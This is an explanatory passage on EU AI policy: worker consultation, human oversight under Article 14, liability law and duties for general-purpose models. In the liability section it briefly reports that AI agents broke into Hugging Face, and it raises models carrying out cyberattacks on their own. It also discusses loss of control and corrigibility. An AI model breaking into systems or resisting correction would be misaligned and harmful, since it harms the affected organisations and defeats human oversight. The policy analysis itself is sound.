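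The clause on stricter national rules, now Article 2(11), matters because the AI Act is a law for the single market, and member states may not restrict AI beyond it unless the Act authorises them to. Without the clause, a software company might have challenged the German rule that a works council must agree before an employer installs technology to monitor staff. ETUC credited this clause, the duty to consult workers and the impact assessment to "the progressive forces in the European Parliament", and the manufacturing unions' federation industriAll Europe used almost the same words. The label presumably means the left and perhaps some liberals. It leaves out the EPP, although most of its members voted for the same text. The clause survived the trilogue easily, probably because it protects governments' own power to legislate.

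Only the ban and this clause apply today. The AI Omnibus postponed the duties for hiring and management software to December 2027 and removed machinery from the high-risk rules that apply directly. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the separate law on machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, by the union leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026), describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The example explains why unions cared about the machinery exemption, which was mostly debated as a matter for industry.

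### From consulting workers to informing them

In its text of June 2023, Parliament required employers to consult workers' representatives before using a high-risk system, "with a view to reaching an agreement", and to inform the employees concerned. The phrase comes from Directive 2002/14/EC, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees. Under that directive, management must give the representatives information in time for them to prepare, meet them, and give a reasoned response to their opinion. If they do not agree, the employer may still go ahead.

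Article 26(7) of the final law (reproduced in Springlex, 2024) only requires employers to tell the affected staff and their representatives that a high-risk system will apply to those staff before it goes into use.

Suppose a supermarket chain with 400 employees buys software that scores staff on reliability and uses the scores to set shifts. Parliament's version would have required the chain to discuss the purchase with the works council, which could have asked for changes, such as not lowering scores for sick leave. The final law only requires the chain to give notice before it starts using the system.

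The works council can still rely on the 2002 directive, which the AI Act leaves untouched, as Recital 92 confirms. But the directive requires consultation on decisions likely to lead to "substantial changes in work organisation", and the council may have to argue that shift software is such a change. Parliament's clause would have made that argument unnecessary. The directive also applies only to companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, depending on the country. Below those thresholds, workers may have only Article 26(7) to rely on, and the recital gives this gap as the reason for the article's duty.

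Parliament conceded on consultation. The governments made a smaller concession by accepting a duty to inform that the Commission had never proposed. *AI Act being blunted?*, a statement by Eurocadres, a union body for professionals and managers, says the Spanish presidency of the Council had proposed two compromises that would "significantly weaken workplace protection". One of them moved the fundamental rights impact assessment away from workplaces. The final law did much the same, so the complaint was well founded.

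This case is hard to explain by party family because Spain's government was led by socialists, although it was negotiating for all the governments and its own proposals may have been different. Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders gives works councils a right to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. The AI Act went about as far, also providing a right to information. Which of Parliament's negotiators conceded the point is unknown, but no social democrat voted against the Act in March 2024.

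Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers about new technology preserved the productivity gains and improved the quality of jobs. The result is evidence against employers' common objection that consultation slows down new technology, though three firms are too few to settle the matter.

### What the bill never contained

In 2017, Delvaux and her colleagues asked what would happen to people whose jobs disappeared, and whether a robot tax or a basic income might help. The AI Act does not address these questions, and no political group could have negotiated such measures into it, because the law rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty. That article covers the single market and excludes laws on taxes or on the rights and interests of employed persons. EU tax laws need the agreement of every member government.

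This also explains why the Act does not oblige employers to bargain collectively over AI. In a recital of June 2023, Parliament wrote that the law should not affect the right to strike or to negotiate and enforce collective agreements, and that the Commission should remain free to propose "specific legislation" for workers affected by AI. Legislators had to justify even the modest duty to inform, in its recital, as a way to protect fundamental rights. Full consultation would have been harder to defend on that ground, which may have helped the governments.

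The social democrats and the unions therefore had good reason to seek laws with a different legal basis. The ETUC and industriAll Europe both called for a separate law on AI at work as soon as Parliament adopted its text in June 2023.

### The Platform Work Directive

One such law, the Platform Work Directive, was already under negotiation. Nicolas Schmit, a social democrat from Luxembourg, was the commissioner behind the proposal of December 2021, and Elisabetta Gualmini of the S&D was Parliament's rapporteur. The directive, adopted in October 2024, covers people who work through apps, such as riders and drivers. It presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise, and contains the EU's first transparency duties for algorithms at work, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*.

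Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must oversee automated decisions that affect working conditions, and workers can get the information behind those decisions, BusinessWorld reported in 2024. The directive goes further than the AI Act by requiring a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also covers automated systems that do not count as AI. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

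It does nothing for the supermarket's employees, though. By 2024, ordinary companies were also managing people with software that began with the platforms. Estimates of how many vary widely with the definition. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) cites estimates that between a quarter and 80% of EU companies use some form of algorithmic management. The resolution also gives a narrower and more useful figure from a survey of workers, 26.5% of whom have their performance monitored by a computer program.

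### Parliament's request of December 2025

In September 2024 von der Leyen asked Roxana Mînzatu, a Romanian social democrat and the incoming commissioner for jobs and skills, for an initiative on algorithmic management, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic management and the future of work in Europe*. Parliament's employment committee began its own report the following year. The rapporteur, Andrzej Buła, was a Polish member of the EPP, so by then the demand no longer came only from the left.

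His draft, published in June 2025, called for a directive that would also have covered self-employed people without staff, according to Inside Privacy's *algorithmic management*. In July, Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reported that every group on the committee supported some framework of rules. The committee adopted the request on 11 November by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions (Agence Europe).

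In plenary, the EPP led the opposition to an explicit call for a legislative initiative, which members removed at the last minute, according to *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI in the workplace* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The adopted text still asks for "a proposal on algorithmic management", after an impact assessment and a test of the effects on competitiveness and small firms. But it no longer specifies a directive and covers only workers and employers.

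Parliament passed it on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 160 | 9 | 0 |
| S&D | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 52 | 10 | 5 |
| Greens/EFA | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| The Left | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| ECR | 4 | 11 | 58 |
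| Patriots for Europe | 1 | 9 | 67 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Non-attached | 19 | 3 | 3 |

The Left, which had opposed the AI Act, voted unanimously for this text. Most of the dissent in the centre came from the liberals, as it had over the robot tax in 2017. The EPP cast 160 votes for the text after first making sure that it did not clearly demand new labour rules, so those votes are limited evidence that the group supported such rules.

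In the annex, Parliament tried to recover through labour law what it had lost in 2023. Any new system that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time would automatically count as a substantial change under the 2002 directive, so the employer would have to consult workers' representatives. This would apply whether or not the system was high-risk. A human would have to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. Employers would not be allowed to process data on workers' emotional states, private conversations or time off duty.

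In its reply of 10 March 2026, the Commission welcomed the resolution and repeated its commitment to respond to such requests "with a legislative act", but made this depend on consultations with employers and unions. It also said it would avoid duplicating the AI Act and the GDPR. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak", according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026).

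Since then the Commission has included algorithmic management in its plan for a Quality Jobs Act. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists it as one of five areas under consultation. Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), doubted that summer whether all five would bring new measures. Mînzatu hoped for a proposal in early December, but the Commission had still not published one on 1 December, when 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters. According to EFBWW, the building workers' federation, their main demands were limits on subcontracting, rules for labour agencies and stronger inspections, and did not include algorithmic management.

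### What Article 14 requires

Human oversight is the part of the AI Act that comes closest to the demand for human control that every party family made. Article 14 is addressed to the maker of a high-risk system, who must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The maker can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the buyer to take, and these must be in proportion to the risk and to how autonomously the system works. The person in charge of oversight must be able to do five things:

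1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

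A recruiter who uses a program to rank 300 job applicants must know, for instance, that it was tested mainly on applications for office jobs and may misjudge a welder. She must understand that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of succeeding in the job. She must be free to invite the person ranked 250th, or to switch the program off and read the applications herself. The reference to a safe state matters more for machines, since cutting the power to a robot that is holding a heavy load could injure someone.

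In principle, police face a stricter rule, under which nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until two competent people have checked it separately. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and these areas account for most of the cases in which an error would do serious harm.

Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and alert the maker and the authorities.

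Technical standards will largely determine how much a recruiter sees on her screen. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, explains that a maker that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. Neither article obliges the recruiter to check any particular ranking. She must be able to overrule the program, but she may accept its list every time.

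### Who strengthened the rules and who weakened them

No party family campaigned against human oversight, and most changes to the oversight rules between 2021 and 2024 were small. The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" a system, but the final law requires only a proper understanding of its relevant capacities and limitations. This change was sensible, since even the developers don't fully understand many systems that learn from data.

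The largest improvement concerned employers and other deployers. The Commission had let them organise oversight as they saw fit. Parliament and the Council both wanted them to assign it to competent people with the authority to act, and this requirement became Article 26(2). The Council also introduced the waiver for police and border authorities.

Parliament itself weakened one rule in its 2023 text, under which an overseer need not be able to stop a system if human interference would increase the risks or "negatively impact the performance". The first exception is reasonable for a system such as an automatic brake. The second could have exempted almost any system, because a maker can usually argue that stopping a program makes it perform worse. The negotiators dropped both exceptions from the final law.

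Parliament, which in 2017 had called for control over intelligent machines "at all times", had thus voted for an exception to the stop-button requirement. Voss had drafted the legal affairs committee's opinion on the article, but the opinion combined amendments from several groups. The S&D, which in 2020 had called for a permanent human review mechanism in every AI system, supported a text that required oversight only for high-risk systems.

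### Does Article 14 answer the demand of 2017?

Article 14 of the AI Act provides almost exactly the "human control and verification" of everyday algorithms that the Green member Max Andersson had written into the 2017 resolution, but only for uses on the high-risk list. The resolution also called for a human surgeon always to make the final decision on an operation, whereas the Act requires only that a person can override the machine.

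The broader demand for control at all times goes beyond Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems and only while they are in use, not during training or testing inside a company. The article also treats each system separately. If the supermarket uses one program to measure speed, another to set shifts and a third to recommend bonuses, the overseer of each may find nothing wrong, even though a slower employee is penalised three times for the same slowness, losing shifts and pay. Konečná of The Left had wanted the law to cover systems that become risky only in combination, but the final text did not include this.

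Article 14 also assumes that a human can notice a mistake and that the machine will stop. Delvaux's deleted warning was about machines for which these assumptions might no longer be true. The Act deals with the most capable models elsewhere.

### Do human overseers catch errors?

Recent research on hiring casts doubt on the assumption that people notice mistakes, even those of today's AI systems. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. They followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews,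 participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs with simulated AI recommendations that favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even when they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake, which may have exaggerated the effect, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not do much better.

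Both experiments are relevant to the second ability in Article 14. The law requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but people who distrust a program can still follow it. Training may help a little. In the CV experiment, participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

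Overseers may also lose the skill they need to spot a system's mistakes. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall. But if doctors do become worse at finding growths, they are also worse at judging whether the AI has missed one.

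In its 2025 resolution, Parliament wrote that oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise" and named automation bias as a risk. It also cited an OECD survey in which 27% of managers said they could not follow the logic of the algorithmic tools they used. Under Article 26, these managers will be in charge of oversight from December 2027. Their employers will have to train them, but will not have to make sure that they still practise doing the job without the software.

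## Liability for harm caused by AI

If a human overseer misses an AI system's mistake and someone is hurt, the AI Act provides for fines, complaints and explanations, but not compensation, which depends on liability law. In 2017, Parliament asked the Commission to adapt that law to robots, but most of the changes it wanted have not been made.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner in a nursery knocks over a high chair and a child breaks an arm. The Dutch government described a similar accident in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a collection of governments' comments. The software may not have recognised the chair, the steering may have failed, or the nursery may have skipped an update. The parents cannot tell which happened, because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence.

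Under fault liability, a claimant must prove that harm occurred, that someone was careless, and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, Delvaux's first choice for robots, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. A reversed burden of proof is a compromise between the two. Fault still matters, but the court presumes it unless the defendant proves otherwise. Lawmakers can apply a similar presumption to the cause of the harm.

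### Parliament's request of October 2020

In 2017 the European Parliament left open whether to adopt strict liability, but by 2020 it wanted strict liability for the riskiest systems. Axel Voss of the EPP wrote its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which includes a complete draft regulation and drops the idea of electronic personhood.

Voss's draft covered operators, meaning whoever controls the risk of running a system. In the nursery example, the operator would be the nursery and possibly the company that keeps updating the software. Claims against the manufacturer would stay under the older law on defective products. The EPP Group quotes Voss as saying he wanted to cover cases "when there is neither a defect nor a fault".

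Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, with no defence except force majeure, and would have to carry insurance. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or serious economic loss. These limits would apply to each operation of a system rather than to each victim, so ten people injured in one accident with losses of €500,000 each would share €2 million and receive €200,000 apiece. They could still bring other claims, for instance over a defective product.

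Voss's proposal defined "high-risk" more narrowly than the AI Act does. It covered autonomous systems that could harm people at random, such as passers-by on a public square. Hiring software, which the AI Act treats as high-risk, would hardly fit. For systems not on the high-risk list, such as a nursery's robot vacuum cleaner, the operator would be presumed at fault. The nursery could escape liability by showing that it had chosen a suitable machine, monitored it and installed the updates.

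Members adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parltrack. That was the largest majority for any AI resolution of those years, and the EPP, social democrats and liberals must all have voted for it in large numbers. But the text also left room to delay legislation. Parliament included, almost word for word, a proposal by Kosma Złotowski of the ECR that analysis and consultation with the member states should come before any law on AI liability (Parltrack's *23 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2020/2014(INL)*). Five years later, opponents argued that such a law was premature.

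### Why liability stayed out of the AI Act

Parliament had voted on AI ethics and liability in separate resolutions on the same day, and the Commission kept the two subjects apart. The AI Act is a product safety law that public authorities enforce, while civil courts decide compensation under rules that differ from country to country. The dispute over which committee would lead on the AI Act separated the subjects further, because the Legal Affairs Committee lost its claim to lead but kept responsibility for liability.

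Fines under the Act go to the public purse. They can therefore punish a company without helping the person it harmed, as Brando Benifei of the S&D has pointed out. A finding that a company broke the Act might help a victim prove fault, but the weight of that finding depends on national law.

### The Commission's weaker directive

The Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. It contained no strict liability, compulsory insurance or presumption that the operator was at fault. It would have changed two things about evidence:

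- A court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, if the claim was plausible. If the company refused during a lawsuit, the court would presume that it had broken its duty of care.
- A court would presume that the company's fault had influenced what the AI system did, or failed to do. The victim first had to prove the fault, show that such an influence was reasonably likely, and prove that the system's output had caused the harm.

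The parents in the nursery case would struggle to meet the last condition, because they cannot tell whether the software or the steering failed. The Dutch government concluded that the directive would increase the burden of proof in the Netherlands instead of reducing it. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also notes that no one may be at fault when a medical system that nobody can interpret causes harm, in which case a presumption about the effects of fault is useless.

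The directive also excluded harm caused by a person who had acted on an AI system's advice. Belgium objected that companies could get round the law by having someone rubber-stamp the output. For example, a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who always accepts a program's ranking would have had to rely on discrimination law, which already eases the burden of proof in some cases.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

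The Commission proposed a revision of the 1985 Product Liability Directive on the same day, and that proposal passed in October 2024. The revised directive treats software, including AI, as a product and holds the manufacturer liable for defects without requiring proof of carelessness. This solves much of the vacuum cleaner problem, because faulty software and faulty steering are both defects in the same machine. Courts can order disclosure of evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

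| | Parliament's request, 2020 | AI Liability Directive, 2022 | Product Liability Directive, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Operators | Anyone at fault | Manufacturers, including software makers |
| Main help for victims | Strict liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for others | Access to evidence, partly presumed cause | No need to prove fault; presumptions in complex cases |
| Harm covered | Life, health, property, some economic loss | Whatever national law covers | Life, health, private property and data |
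| EU limit on compensation | €2 million or €1 million | None | None |
| Outcome | The Commission did not propose it | Withdrawn in 2025 | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

Only individuals can claim under the new directive, so a company cannot claim if an AI agent breaks into its computers. A rejected job applicant with no physical or psychological injury cannot claim either. The directive also does not cover a model that a developer is still testing and has not put on the market. Baker McKenzie notes that victims must use national law for other claims based on fault.

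### Which governments and parties resisted

Parliament suspended work on the AI Liability Directive until it had passed the AI Act. By the time the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024, voters had elected a more right-wing Parliament and many governments had lost interest. According to France, most governments had expressed major reservations at a meeting in May.

Their written comments that October show that their objections differed. France thought its own courts could already handle AI liability cases and did not want to resume negotiations. Italy feared "veiled forms of strict liability", and Denmark wanted to limit the directive to high-risk systems. Czechia said it was hard to judge the rules without experience of such cases. Belgium and Austria complained that the directive did too little for victims to justify its complexity. Latvia suggested considering strict liability,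 particularly for banned systems. Croatia supported the presumption of causation.

*EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that France, Italy and Denmark were the most vocal in trying to stop the directive in November. Their prime ministers came from three different families: Michel Barnier from the EPP's French member party, Giorgia Meloni from the ECR's Italian one, and Mette Frederiksen from the Danish Social Democrats. France had held the same view in May under a liberal prime minister, Gabriel Attal. National attachment to existing civil law explains this opposition better than party affiliation does.

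The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025)). The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just attacked European AI rules at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have played a part but that the directive was already in trouble. The governments' comments, which predate Donald Trump's re-election, support this second point. But the Commission's stated reason does not fully explain the withdrawal. Poland, which chaired the Council until June, wanted to continue, and the Commission was under pressure to simplify EU law.

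Parties mattered more in Parliament. In the internal market committee, the EPP, Renew and the Patriots rejected the proposed AI liability directive, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. So did Złotowski, who was drafting the committee's opinion. On 20 May 2025 the committee adopted the opinion, which called for rejecting the directive, by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*). The EPP and Renew had helped negotiate Parliament's 2020 request for much stricter rules.

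Voss did not follow his group. He warned of a "Wild West" and, with Benifei, wrote to the Commission asking for an updated directive (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). The Commission officially withdrew its proposal in October. On 3 December the legal affairs committee, where Voss was rapporteur, voted against taking the Commission to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

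### The debate of October 2026

The European Parliament discussed liability again on 22 October 2026, in a plenary debate on global AI governance. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Alex Agius Saliba of the social democrats called the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive a mistake and asked for the directive back (S&D Group, *S&Ds on AI governance*). Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). If a phone charger explodes, she said, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable.

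Arba Kokalari of the EPP replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. The AI Omnibus, which she had negotiated, weakened this argument by postponing much of the Act, and even the complete Act would not provide compensation for harm. Voss again disagreed with his colleague and included liability among the requirements he wanted for AI, alongside international inspections.

Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance by the Council" and said that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

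The liberals may be reconsidering their position. On 10 November two Renew members held a seminar with Megan Garcia, an American lawyer who believes that chatbots contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) raises the question of how easily families can obtain redress, but does not propose reviving the directive.

### Discipline for developers or a burden on European firms?

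In 2020 Parliament said liability should compensate victims and give companies a financial reason to avoid causing harm. The second purpose matters most for advanced models, because regulators can only check for dangers they have thought of, and developers usually know more about their models than regulators do. A developer that must pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to look for dangers regulators have missed, and to do so before release if the law covers testing.

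In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when large companies ran experiments that could cause harm. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

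Liability is least effective against the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The threat of damages would do more to prevent a costly break-in than an attack that killed thousands. The limits on damages in Voss's 2020 draft would have weakened the incentive much further, since €2 million is trivial for a company like OpenAI. The 2022 directive was not designed for such companies either, and France pointed out that it did not specifically cover the makers of the most capable general-purpose models.

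The argument about European competitiveness depends on who would be liable. Many European firms use models built by American companies, so a law that made operators liable would affect European hospitals and logistics firms as well as technology companies. Those hospitals and logistics firms would have to buy insurance for systems they cannot inspect. In 2024 Denmark raised the concern that a broad presumption would push makers of low-risk systems to pay for safeguards meant for high-risk ones.

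Kokalari's objection is weaker against a law aimed at the developers of the most capable models, most of which are not European. Those developers might pass some of the cost on to European customers, but a European company that suffered a break-in would have someone to sue. There is also a commercial argument for liability. Kai Zenner, who works for Voss, argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025) that trust would stimulate demand for European AI, and Voss had promised in 2020 that common rules would spare companies a patchwork of national ones.

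Neither side has much evidence from actual cases, as Czechia's comment suggests. But a narrow law on developers that covers tests as well as products would address the incidents of 2026 better than the directive the social democrats want back. Van Sparrentak's proposal comes closest, but it would still have to get past the governments that resisted a much milder text.

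## General-purpose models and frontier safety

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models because it regulated AI by "intended purpose", the use for which a maker offers a system. A language model that can rank applicants, summarise a contract or write a poem has no single purpose, so its developer would usually have had no duties. A small firm that built a hiring tool on such a model would have had to vouch for training data that only the developer had seen.

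EU governments began drafting duties for "general purpose" AI systems before ChatGPT existed, during France's Council presidency in the first half of 2022. The position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk duties should apply to these systems. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, the final law, links its rules on general-purpose AI to the rapid spread of generative AI that followed.

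Members of Parliament had tabled their amendments months before ChatGPT appeared. They could add rules for the new models only through the unsigned compromise amendments that the negotiators wrote in early 2023, so it is harder than usual to tell which group wanted what. The best evidence is a letter that ten of the fourteen negotiators signed while they were still drafting those amendments.

### The letter of April 2023

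In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The Jerusalem Post reported that Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other technology figures backed the letter, which warned of machines that could "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans. Members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit* dates the reply to 17 April.

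| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| EPP | Axel Voss, Deirdre Clune, Eva Maydell |
| Greens/EFA | Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Marcel Kolaja |
| S&D | Brando Benifei, Petar Vitanov |
| Renew | Dragoș Tudorache, Svenja Hahn |
| ECR | Kosma Złotowski, Rob Rooken |

The negotiators for The Left and Identity and Democracy did not sign.

The twelve members shared "some of the concerns" in the pause letter but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also a signal that the subject needed serious political attention, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*.

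They promised to put rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" into the AI Act. They also asked von der Leyen and the US president, Joe Biden, to convene a global summit to agree on first principles for developing, controlling and deploying "very powerful" AI. They urged democracies to consider how to oversee such AI and other countries to show restraint. They called on companies to make their models safer, talk more openly to regulators and "ensure that they maintain control over the evolution" of what they were building.

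More party families expressed concern about control of the most powerful AI in this text than in any other from these years. Voss had cut the warning about loss of control from Delvaux's draft in 2016, and in 2021 he had dismissed machines that "break free" as hypothetical. Seventeen months later he asked companies to keep control. But the members did not say that the law should enforce this request, and they did not ask for a pause or a limit on what anyone could train.

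The summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, although the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened it.

### Parliament's duties for foundation models

Parliament kept the promise two months later. EUR-Lex reproduces the new Article 28b, under which the developer of a foundation model had to do the following before releasing it:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
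- examine its data sources for suitability and bias;
- achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout the model's life;
- run a quality management system, give clear instructions to firms building on the model, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- register the model in an EU database.

Developers of models that generate text, images or video also had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training.

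Parliament's version of the law used the word "corrigibility" without defining it. AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down even when this conflicts with its own goal. Members may have meant only that developers should be able to fix faults. If they meant the term in the researchers' sense, it was the nearest Parliament came to a legal duty against loss of control. The word does not appear in the final law's duties for models.

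The article's main weakness was that it treated all foundation models alike, including open-source ones. A university that released a modest language model would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The article also listed only general risks, and did not mention weapons or models acting on their own.

### The French, German and Italian paper

By autumn the Spanish presidency was working on a graduated approach, with stricter requirements for more powerful models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing this approach. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the law. Reuters, which saw the paper, quoted the phrase "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and reported that the commitments would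 cover large and small developers. Euractiv (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

Table.Media reported that the three governments called the statutory alternative "untested norms". Their main argument, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, was that the AI Act regulates applications, not technology, because the risks lie in how people apply AI.

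The argument for regulating uses rather than models works well for most of what the AI Act covers. The same language model is harmless in a crossword app but can do damage in a benefits office, so it makes sense to put the duties on the benefits office. The argument works badly for severe misuse. Someone who wants a model's help to build a biological weapon will not register as a deployer or appoint a human overseer, so only the developer can reduce the risk. The argument has the same gap when a model does something nobody asked for, because there is no responsible user to regulate in either case.

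The parties in the three governments came from nearly the whole Parliament.

| Country | Governing parties in November 2023 | Their groups in Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | SPD, Greens, FDP | S&D, Greens/EFA, Renew |
| France | Renaissance, MoDem, Horizons | Renew |
| Italy | Fratelli d'Italia, Lega, Forza Italia | ECR, Identity and Democracy, EPP |

Each of the five groups whose members had signed the April letter thus had a member party in a government that now opposed binding rules for foundation models. Franziska Brantner, the Green state secretary in Germany's economics ministry, defended the paper as balancing opportunities and risks, while Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak were negotiating for the Greens in Parliament on the basis of Article 28b.

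The liberals were the most openly divided. Tudorache led for Parliament, and Hahn, of the FDP, had signed the promise to regulate these models. But Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister and also of the FDP, wanted the law to regulate only applications, and he withheld his agreement to the final text until the end of January 2024. Emmanuel Macron, whose party was the largest delegation in Renew, complained two days after the December deal that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. His government had also changed its position, since France had chaired the talks in 2022 when the Council first drafted duties for general-purpose AI.

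Taylor Wessing attributes the three governments' resistance to pressure from domestic AI companies. These were probably Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which both developed general-purpose models. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, was advising Mistral. Company pressure explains the French and German positions better than Italy's, since Italy had no comparable developer.

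In response to the paper, a group of AI experts warned the German government on 28 November that an AI Act that did not cover foundation models would be a historic failure. The Commission meanwhile offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties.

### What Articles 51 to 55 require

The final law resembles that compromise. It replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and has two levels of duties.

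| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All, through codes | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Legal force | Binding | Codes of conduct, no initial sanctions | Binding, with a code as one way to comply |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | Left to the codes | Models with systemic risk only |
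| Reporting serious incidents | No duty in Article 28b | Left to the codes | Models with systemic risk only |
| Registration | Every model | None | Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk |

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements unless their model poses a systemic risk. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

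Article 51 sets out which models have systemic risk. The law defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models, with effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*).

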